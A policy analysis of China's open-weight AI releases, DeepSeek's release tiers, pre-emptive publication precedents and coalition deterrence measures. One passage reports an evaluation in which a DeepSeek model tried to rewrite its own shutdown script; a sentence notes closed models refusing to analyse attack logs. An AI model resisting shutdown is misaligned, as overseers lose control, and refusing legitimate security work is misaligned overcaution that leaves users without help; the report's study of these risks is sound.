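Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, after the registration requirement had begun. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent on the same test.

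Moonshot gave up some performance by making the removal, which is more convincing evidence of concern than a statement would be. But the protection is modest. The model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, yet the published model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal because the model never learned the filtered material. But a competent group could fine-tune the model on the plentiful public material about cyberattacks.

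It is also unclear what prompted the filtering. Moonshot probably trained the model before the draft rule came out, although the ministries say they consulted the main companies before publishing it. American officials were threatening sanctions over Chinese models in the same months, and the company may also have been worried about misuse. Whatever the reason, Moonshot, one of China's most committed publishers of open models, accepted a model that was weaker in one dangerous field and still released it.

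Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is weak evidence of a move away from open release, because Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and has a large cloud business through which to sell access. In early December it published a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which shows that a company can go along with the state's support for open source while keeping its best model closed.

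DeepSeek went further on 3 December and published rules for deciding which weights it will release. It assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In each area the model falls into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
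|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek tests the models without the filters of its online service. A model approved for the service needs separate approval before DeepSeek publishes it (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

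The tiers are relative, so they loosen when other companies release stronger models. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open model scored 160 in October and the best closed one 171. If DeepSeek used that index, a model scoring 165 would be in L2. If Moonshot then published one that scored 168, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, even though it would be just as good at hacking.

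A coalition freeze would have the opposite effect. Chinese models normally trail the closed frontier, so few reach L3 today. If the members stopped at a ceiling, the closed frontier would stop there too, and any DeepSeek model above the ceiling would be in L3. Under its own rules, DeepSeek would then need the strongest evidence of safety for the same models on which the coalition wants restraint.

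However, DeepSeek can change these rules at any time. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Liu doubts that AI companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### What China has agreed to abroad

On 23 July 2026, six days after Xi's speech, APEC issued a statement that combined open-source AI with "strong security assurance". China chaired APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, that year. The wording fits Webster's view that the Chinese government wants both. But APEC works by consensus and does not bind its members, and because the phrase sets no level of risk, governments with very different policies can accept it.

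Nothing made public from the US–China talks restricts open release. The two governments set up their dialogue and incident channel in September. After the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

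Beijing might accept a narrow limit on one dangerous ability while rejecting a general limit on open models. China and the United States have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). When China's Commerce Ministry explained its draft rule, it also offered to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology.

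A designer should plan for Chinese companies to keep publishing very strong models during 2027, while reducing some abilities and keeping some flagships closed. Webster's reading is somewhat better supported, because the government has created a licensing system that a purely open strategy would not need. But the government is not known to have blocked a release yet, so nobody can say how dangerous a model would have to be for it to do so.

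### The risks most likely to change the policy

Cyberattacks are the most likely reason for a clampdown. The ministry justified its draft partly by the danger that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. In July, Lawfare predicted that hackers would use open models in ways that embarrass the Communist Party, and that regulation would follow. A serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks would be an obvious trigger if investigators could trace it to a Chinese model. Some pressure goes the other way, since FDD reports that Chinese cybersecurity companies close to the state had called for domestic models as strong as Mythos, but Beijing can have such models without letting anyone publish them.

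There is less evidence about biological weapons. DeepSeek's rules cover biological risks, and the October draft would ban exports of certain technology involving pathogens, but in its section on biomedicine, not AI. China has as much to fear from a pandemic as any other country, so a convincing test of a model's dangerous capabilities could change minds quickly, but such a test is difficult to produce. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements of these capabilities, some decisions about what to publish may be wrong, and the effects of a mistake would spread worldwide.

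Chinese officials often mention loss of control, but they use the phrase for more than AI that escapes human command. In the ministry's explanation of the draft, the risk of technology getting out of control also applies to solar panels and biomedicine. Chinese researchers do study the narrower danger. About a week before DeepSeek published its rules, a Concordia AI evaluation found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Downloaded weights come without the filters, so the higher figure applies to open release. The result is a reason for caution, but it is far from an accident that would force the government to act.

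**Domestic politics.** Webster thinks the Party is unlikely to turn against open models once dissidents can use them, though many observers expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Users can partly get around the last two obstacles by removing refusals and running smaller models on cheap machines. Webster's main argument does not depend on those obstacles, because a dissident with an uncensored model would still have to spread the results through monitored channels.

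### Signs of tightening or loosening

Most of the useful signs are public, and a coalition could check them every month.

| What to watch | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| The final export catalogue | Open release needs case-by-case approval | The automatic licence stays and the thresholds rise |
| A strong hacking model | The ministries class it as a banned malicious-code tool | They license it like any other model |
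| Flagships from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek | Two of the three keep their best model closed | All three publish within weeks of launch |
| DeepSeek's own rules | DeepSeek withholds an L3 model | It drops the tiers or publishes without the evidence |
| Talks with Washington | A joint text mentions open weights | The dialogue lapses |

A longer wait between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights may be the earliest warning that China will stop releasing its strongest models. The wait was 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai planned about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and publicly explained why. An unexplained wait of two or three months at a company that normally publishes quickly would suggest that officials were reviewing the model or that the company expected them to object. If several companies delayed at once, a government decision would be the more likely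 cause.

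## Recognise releases meant to head off future rules

A company that expects stricter rules may hold its weights back to avoid trouble or publish them quickly while that is still legal. A release rushed out for this reason is a fait accompli that changes what later rules can achieve.

An open release can head off future rules in three ways. Nobody can recall a released model, so banning it later prevents less harm. Users and companies come to depend on the model and lobby to keep it. Courts or officials may treat the release as a precedent, which would make a ban harder to defend.

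Let B be the harm a ban would prevent, C the loss to people who use the model, F the effort of passing and defending the ban, and q the chance that it survives. The ban is worth attempting if q(B − C) − F is positive. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three rows changes one of them.

| Situation | q | B | C | F | Value of attempting a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
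| Copies are in circulation | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2.9 |
| Many users depend on the model | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | −1.1 |
| Courts or officials see a precedent | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 2 | −0.2 |

Any one of these changes can be enough to defeat a ban. Some carry over to the next model more than others, as two cases from outside AI help show.

### PGP and the export rules on encryption

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, had a half-written program for encrypting email. A US Senate bill that year said communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The passage was non-binding, but it alarmed him. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalls in Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*. He worked on the program for months, missed five mortgage payments in a row, and released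 it free in June as Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP.

The Senate dropped the passage shortly afterwards. Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP* attributes this to protests by civil libertarians and industry groups, so the release probably did little to defeat the measure that prompted it. The first version was also rushed, and a good codebreaker could have broken it. A much stronger second version came out in September 1992.

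US law then treated encryption software as a munition and banned its export without a licence. Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, and a federal grand jury investigated PGP's spread abroad. The government dropped the investigation in early 1996, by which time the publicity had made PGP more popular.

Because Zimmermann never stood trial, the main court rulings came from cases brought by two professors. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code, the human-readable text of a program, was a form of expression. It struck down the export licensing scheme because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely and faced no court review. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software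 is not expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. But the court said national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider under new export rules.

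Those new rules had already given the publishers most of what they wanted. In January the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) relaxed its restrictions on publicly available encryption source code, including code posted on the internet. The change was partly meant to take account of open-source development, according to the Federal Register (2000). It came after the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and before the Sixth Circuit ruled, so neither decision compelled it, though the risk of losing in court may have played a part. Zimmermann gives PGP some of the credit, along with years of public outcry and pressure from industry, but nobody can say how much sooner the rules changed because of PGP.

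The release made it impossible to take PGP away from its users. It also spread the skill of making such programs. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recounts that a retired National Security Agency official told him the agency had worried about that spread. But the release did not stop Congress from passing a law in 1994 that made phone companies build wiretapping access into their switches. By 2021, Zimmermann saw governments in Australia, Britain and the United States pushing back against encrypted messaging again.

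He also credits PGP with helping to evacuate 8,000 civilians safely during the Kosovo conflict and with protecting witnesses to war crimes in Guatemala. A release that heads off a bad rule may therefore do good.

### Defense Distributed and the gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. According to Motherboard, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, and it did, but copies stayed on other sites. Wilson told Popular Science (2013) "we win", citing the number of downloads.

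He was right about the Liberator, but the group had other files it wanted to publish. According to Lawfare, the State Department decided that export controls covered six of the original files and several new ones. The group sued in 2015, arguing that the restriction was absurd because the files were already online.

The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The restriction also covered unpublished files, including instructions for milling a metal part of an AR-15 rifle, and the majority thought most of the potential harm had not happened yet. If the court let the group publish while the case continued and the group then lost, the new files would stay online permanently. The government's best argument for stopping the next release was therefore that files could not be recalled once published, which Wilson had counted as his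 victory.

The dissenting judge pointed out that in nearly forty years the State Department had never enforced these controls against an internet posting. Officials who tolerate one publication can expect somebody to cite it against them later.

Defense Distributed eventually settled with the federal government, but the dispute continued in New Jersey, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) describes. In 2018 the state made it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone there who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. It also banned unlicensed people from printing guns, a rule the state can enforce whether or not the files are available. Defense Distributed mailed its files on memory cards for a few months. It resumed online distribution in 2020 but screens out people abroad and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

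In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the group's challenge to the law (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression, and that the group had not said enough about its files to show they were anything more. The group petitioned the Supreme Court in August, the Court asked New Jersey for a response, and the state sought an extension to 25 November (*No. 26-184*, 2026).

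These rulings do not clearly cover model weights. Bernstein could show that cryptographers read source code to learn from it, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how a model works. American courts have not settled the question, and their answer would not bind other countries.

### Motive, effect and ordinary timing in AI

It is hard to find a developer of open models who has stated the motive of heading off future rules as plainly as Zimmermann did. That is only weak evidence that the motive is absent. Even Zimmermann did not say during the investigation that he wanted PGP to spread around the world, because saying so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. A developer's actions and their timing are better evidence of motive.

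Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models could gain two years to comply by releasing a model in Europe just before 2 August 2025. Their duties began to apply on that date, but models already on the European market have until 2 August 2027. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August, three days after the cutoff, so the timing gives little sign of a rush to beat it. The extra time may have been worth little anyway, because the Act exempts many open models from some of the duties. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which the company launched two days later.

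Ordinary commercial timing explains two Chinese releases better than fear of a ban does. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eight days after the press reported that officials were considering a bar on public release, but nobody trains such a model in eight days, and the company took about as long to publish the weights as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Z.ai had been at the meeting with officials, yet it delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work, which a company racing to beat a ban would have skipped.

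A release can make later rules harder to pass whatever its motive. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Many of these are experiments that few people would fight for, so companies with money at stake probably matter more. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, how a company earns money helps predict its position on open models. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. After the July 2026 industry letter, it formed an alliance with more than 25 other members that asks for regulatory support for open models.

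Some of this dependence is a good reason to hesitate over a ban. Hugging Face turned to open models after the July break-in because closed ones refused to analyse the attack logs.

A release can also provoke rules. After Meta's first LLaMA model and DeepSeek-R1 came out, members of Congress proposed bills that would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload or even download others.

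In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so a single strong release, by anyone and for any reason, would have exempted every weaker closed model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. An agreement whose ceiling rises to match outside releases has the same weakness.

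### How announcing a limit can speed up releases

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar problem with fossil fuels, which he called the green paradox. A policy meant to reduce emissions can bring them forward if producers know it is coming. Suppose an oil producer can earn $50 from a barrel today or $55 in a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Next year's $55 is worth about $52 today, so the producer waits. If the government announces a $10 tax starting next year, waiting earns only $45, worth about $43 today, so the producer pumps the oil immediately.

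A future limit on open release can have the same effect. Suppose three developers finish training dangerous models in months 1, 5 and 9. Each plans to test its model for three months and then publish it. In month 0 a coalition announces a limit that will bind all three. They will obey it once it takes effect, but each would rather skip the tests than lose the chance to publish.

| Limit takes effect | Models published | Releases prevented |
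|---|---|---|
| Never | Months 4, 8 and 12, all tested | None |
| Month 10 | Months 4 and 8 tested, month 9 untested | None |
| Month 2 | Month 1, untested | Two |
| At once | None | Three |

With ten months' notice, the limit prevents no releases, and one model comes out three months early and untested. If the third developer had ignored the announcement, the limit would have stopped its release. PGP's release followed this pattern in response to a non-binding passage, which suggests that even a proposal can prompt a release.

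The comparison with oil is imperfect. Burning a barrel this year leaves one fewer to burn next year, so part of the harm just happens sooner instead of later. An early model release might otherwise never have happened. But nobody can publish a model before it exists, which limits how far a release can be brought forward.

The announcement also affects only developers who expect the limit to bind or otherwise disadvantage them. A holdout that is sure it will stay outside the agreement doesn't need to release before the limit takes effect. Rushed releases are most likely from companies in member countries and in countries considering joining.

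### Choosing dates and thresholds

Short notice is the simplest remedy. A coalition can negotiate quietly and announce the limit on the day it takes effect. But outsiders then have little chance to point out mistakes, and evaluators may not be ready. Negotiations can also leak, as China's July consultations did. China combined speed with consultation by applying its registration requirement while the draft catalogue was still open for comment. A coalition could similarly impose a temporary standstill and work out the details during it.

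A retroactive cut-off date gives the coalition more time to adopt a rule. The coalition announces in month 0 that the final rule will cover every model published from that day on, even if it adopts the rule only in month 10. If all three developers in the example believe this, none gains by hurrying. Suppose a developer gains 5 from publishing early and loses 8 if its model later falls under the rule. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of adoption is above 62.5 percent. A coalition with a record of abandoned proposals would therefore get little from a cut-off date.

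Such a date also raises a fairness problem. Many legal systems forbid punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, so the consequences would have to be regulatory, such as compulsory evaluation or the loss of an exemption. If the coalition never adopts the rule, developers will have delayed useful models for nothing. And if someone publishes a model anyway, the cut-off date provides no way to withdraw it.

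Another way is to set the limit at the next level of capability, because no company can rush out a model it does not have. The threshold must be above the strongest existing model, including unreleased ones, because a company can publish any finished model at short notice. The coalition would have to give up on controlling models below the threshold. It would also have to choose a threshold for models that nobody has been able to test, so it may set the threshold too high to prevent the harm or so low that it blocks useful releases. Given the lag of about six months, the limit should be in force within that time after the first closed model reaches the threshold.

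A milder rule gives developers less reason to rush a release. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks, but it would accept a requirement that developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. A developer that waits until this rule applies loses some time but can still release its model. The drawback is that it can do so even if the model did badly in the evaluation.

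### What a release leaves open to regulation

The main reply to worries about a fait accompli is that a release locks in only one level of capability. The Liberator files are still online, yet the Fifth Circuit left the restriction on the group's newer files in place. In the formula at the start, B returns to 10 for a stronger, unpublished model. C might be 5, because some users were counting on a free upgrade. If q is still 0.9, attempting a ban is worth 2.5.

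If a precedent has lowered q to 0.3, the result is −0.5. Precedent can therefore do more than the loss of control over one file to protect future models. A coalition that decides to tolerate a release should say publicly that its decision covers only that model, and give its reasons. Otherwise, others may later treat its silence as acceptance, much as the dissenting judge treated the State Department's inaction.

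The reply also needs some correction for AI, because fine-tuning can make a published model more capable, as it did with GLM-5.2. A release therefore sets only a minimum level of capability.

The reply is more reassuring if harm keeps growing with capability. Once PGP was strong enough to keep a message secret, its users had most of what they needed, and controls on later programs could not take that away. The Liberator was a crude single-shot pistol, so controls on better designs still mattered. Hacking is more like the gun, since each stronger model can break into systems that the last one could not. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be more like PGP, because one release might be enough to cause the harm, and limits on later models would then come too late.

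## Decide whether threats and penalties can stop a release

A coalition may threaten to punish a holdout for releasing its model. In the three-actor example, a penalty above 5 was enough to keep A from releasing, but A was certain to suffer it. A real developer can hope to escape punishment, so the penalty has to be larger.

### When a threat deters

The threat of a penalty deters a developer from releasing a model if the penalty's cost multiplied by its probability is greater than the developer's gain from the release. If the gain is worth $1 billion and the chance of a penalty is 30 percent, the penalty must cost the developer more than about $3.3 billion. If the chance is 10 percent, it must cost more than $10 billion.

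A company cannot lose more than it is worth. In July 2026 Moonshot was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026). If publishing a model is worth $1 billion to a company valued at $50 billion, and the company thinks the chance of punishment is below 2 percent, even a penalty that would ruin it is too small to deter it. Harsher threats therefore cannot make up for a reputation for not carrying them out.

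The developer may also have a chance q of suffering the penalty even if it holds back. The condition then becomes (p − q) × C > G. With p at 30 percent and q at 25 percent, the penalty must cost the developer over $20 billion, instead of the $3.3 billion needed when q is zero. A coalition that wants to deter a release has to convince the developer that it will not be penalized if it holds back.

Once the weights are public, punishment cannot restore the limit, so the threat works only if the developer believes it beforehand. The developer has good reason to doubt it, because punishing a release would harm the members through lost trade and retaliation, and they would gain only a warning to the next developer. If the harm to them is 4 and the warning is worth 3, they do better to let the release pass, and a developer that can work this out will publish. Members can make the threat more believable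 by writing the penalty into law, so that it takes effect automatically unless they vote to stop it. They can also pick a penalty that does them little harm.

Denying a developer the chips it needs can work even if the developer doesn't believe the coalition's threats. Suppose a developer has an 80 percent chance of finishing a model above the limit this year and will publish it once finished. If chip controls cut that chance to 40 percent, they halve the risk of a release. The coalition also doesn't have to prove which developers intend to publish. But denial comes too late for a model that is already finished, and it also restricts developers who would have kept their models closed.

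### The threats over Kimi K3

The closest thing to a test of deterrence so far is Washington's dispute with Moonshot in 2026.

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published the additions. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company, and the government is likely to refuse it. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalation.

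China had given him grounds for that fear. In September 2025 the department extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which added an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after the two presidents met in Busan in October, Washington suspended the rule for a year (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). The department had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but it added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. Any Chinese developer could see that record when the threats began.

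Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on all Chinese open models, though officials distanced themselves from the report. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could sanction foreign developers that steal from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Bessent also wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

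The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to chips, but an official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary. Moonshot published the weights on schedule on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

Neither accusation was about publishing weights. Bessent said the administration supported open-source models and objected only to theft. Keeping Kimi K3 closed would not have undone any distillation or returned any chips, so Moonshot had little reason to think that withholding the weights would protect it from penalties. In the formula, p and q were nearly equal, so almost no penalty would have been large enough to stop the release.

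Both accusations were also open to dispute. According to Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to build Kimi K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Fable 5 had come out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and had been unavailable for almost three of them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporting the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023. Renting time on somebody else's chips abroad was still legal in July. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had both acquired servers and accessed chips in Thailand, but only acquiring the servers was clearly forbidden.

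China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation as baseless and promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. In the same statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies distil from Chinese models too. There is some support for this claim in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen while training one of its own models.

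By mid-October the Commerce Department had not listed Moonshot, and no report of a listing had appeared by early December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to an Energy Department notice of 27 October that Tao describes. But that order targeted a different company and cited supply-chain and data-security risks. In the same month Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers, so the American market was still open to Chinese models.

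A vague threat over something other than publication, from a government with a recent record of backing down, did not stop a release that was days away. Nobody threatened to punish publication itself, so the case cannot show that such a threat would fail. Moonshot also had less than a week to react, and cancelling a release date it had already announced would have looked like surrender. The more lasting effect may be that later threats are less credible, since Moonshot published a second strong model without suffering the penalties that officials had threatened after the first.

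### The rule on remote access to chips

In November Washington moved from making threats to denying access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on renting chips from abroad, which took effect on the 19th. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That is unusual for an export rule and suggests that the White House wanted it. The administration was willing to issue it in the same month that the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

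Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for such chips whoever their customers are. Moonshot had allegedly used the GB300s in Thailand. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence and that data centres must check who owns their customers.

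The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought as much progress, Moonshot's pace would fall by at least half. In the freeze calculation, halving the outsider's pace caused a six-month delay in public access to an ability six months above the ceiling, far more than the July threats achieved.

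Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and the one about Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, which a licensing rule may not produce. Developers also adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. When Kimi K3's weights came out, the model could already run on Alibaba's hardware and on a platform using Huawei's chips. But this compatibility mainly helps with running the model, and Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training.

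The rule does not discourage publication itself, because it treats a company that keeps its models closed the same as one that releases them. It may even push developers that are short of chips towards publishing. A coalition could correct this by granting licences only to developers that submit their models for testing and withhold the weights of models above the limit. Developers would then have a reason to withhold weights, and the coalition could quickly withdraw the licence of any developer that broke these conditions.

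### The available measures

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to harshest. The speeds assume that members already have the legal powers they need.

| Measure | Target | Speed | Risk of escalation | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Developers in member countries | Days | Low | Similar weights appear from outside |
| Chip controls | Developers still training a model | Months | Medium to high | New models arrive on the old schedule |
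| Entity List | Companies that need American technology | Weeks, or over a year if diplomacy intervenes | Medium to high | The company buys through intermediaries or changes suppliers |
| Financial sanctions | Companies, owners and investors | Days | High | Domestic investors replace foreign ones |
| Penalties on third parties | Data centres, chip sellers and banks | Weeks to months | Medium, including with friendly countries | Shell companies take over the contracts |
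| Prosecution | Individuals | Years | Low at home, higher abroad | The accused stays out of reach |
| Sabotage | Training runs | Months of preparation | Very high | The developer restarts from a backup |
| Military force | Data centres | Days | Extreme | The weights survive elsewhere |

#### Export controls on weights

The January 2025 US export controls on model weights, which Hogan Lovells (2025) described as worldwide, exempted published weights. Such an exemption is hard to avoid because an export licence lets a seller send something to a particular recipient, and published weights have none. When the developer is outside the coalition, its members also have no exporter to license or refuse.

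Closed models are much easier to control than open ones. A US order of 12 June blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A coalition could also treat posting weights online as an export, as the US once did with encryption software. That would stop only law-abiding companies in member countries.

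Keeping released weights out of a country is no easier. Semafor's technology editor argued in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) that nobody can stop software at the border and that countries should strengthen their own defences instead.

#### Entity List

Listing restricts what a company can buy, but not what it can publish or who may download it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, each the best open model at hacking when it came out, and has set up a data centre that runs only Chinese chips. The threat of listing could not deter these releases because the company was already on the list. Listing may still have slowed Z.ai, since nobody knows how much stronger its models would have been with free access to American chips.

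A list also has to be kept up to date. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology, which the department listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The department had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name. A developer of open models is easier to track than Tenco because it wants people to know who made its models, but the intermediaries that buy its chips are not.

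#### Financial sanctions

The US Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. This could hurt a start-up more than listing does, because it also deters foreign banks and investors that depend on the dollar. Moonshot was vulnerable in July because it was raising money and might have gone public in Hong Kong later in the year. But DeepSeek's October funding from two Chinese companies suggests that the best-known developers can raise enough money at home.

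Sanctions work best before a company raises money. Once it has closed a large funding round, it can spend the money on its next model whatever the US government does.

#### Penalties on third parties

Developers depend on companies that have much less at stake in any one model. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia earns $20 million from a Chinese developer and would lose $500 million if it could no longer buy American chips. It will turn the developer away if it thinks serving it carries more than a 4 percent chance of losing access to the chips. The developer might accept a much higher risk, because the model is its whole business.

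The remote-access rule uses this difference, and some chip sellers have already been stricter than it requires. According to The Business Times, data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

The burden falls partly on countries that a coalition would like to recruit. Malaysia and Brazil did not publish Kimi K3, yet their data centres now need licences. Intermediaries can also hide the real customer. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf. Members could extend penalties to whole countries through a treaty's trade provisions, but that needs a separate legal design.

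#### Prosecution

Publishing one's own model in Beijing is not a crime in the United States, so an American case against a foreign developer would have to rest on something else, such as smuggling chips or stealing trade secrets. China does not extradite its citizens, so an indictment would mostly stop the accused from travelling. Adding a developer to the Entity List can help create a case, because supplying a listed company without a licence is an offence. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven American export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June came from Entity List violations.

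Prosecution is far more useful inside the coalition. An employee who steals a member company's weights and posts them has a home and a career to lose and no government to protect them, and prison is a heavier penalty for that person than a fine is for a company. But the law has to be clear in advance, or a case may only draw attention to the release, as the investigation of PGP did.

### Sabotage and force

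In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

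The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name implies. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it can do even if it did not see the attack coming. But a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how far along the rival is and be able to stop it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) make this their main objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They think projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They also point out that a project has to be secure enough to keep its weights from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for foreign governments to watch and damage it. Few developers could deliberately keep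 their security within that range. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a regime as high.

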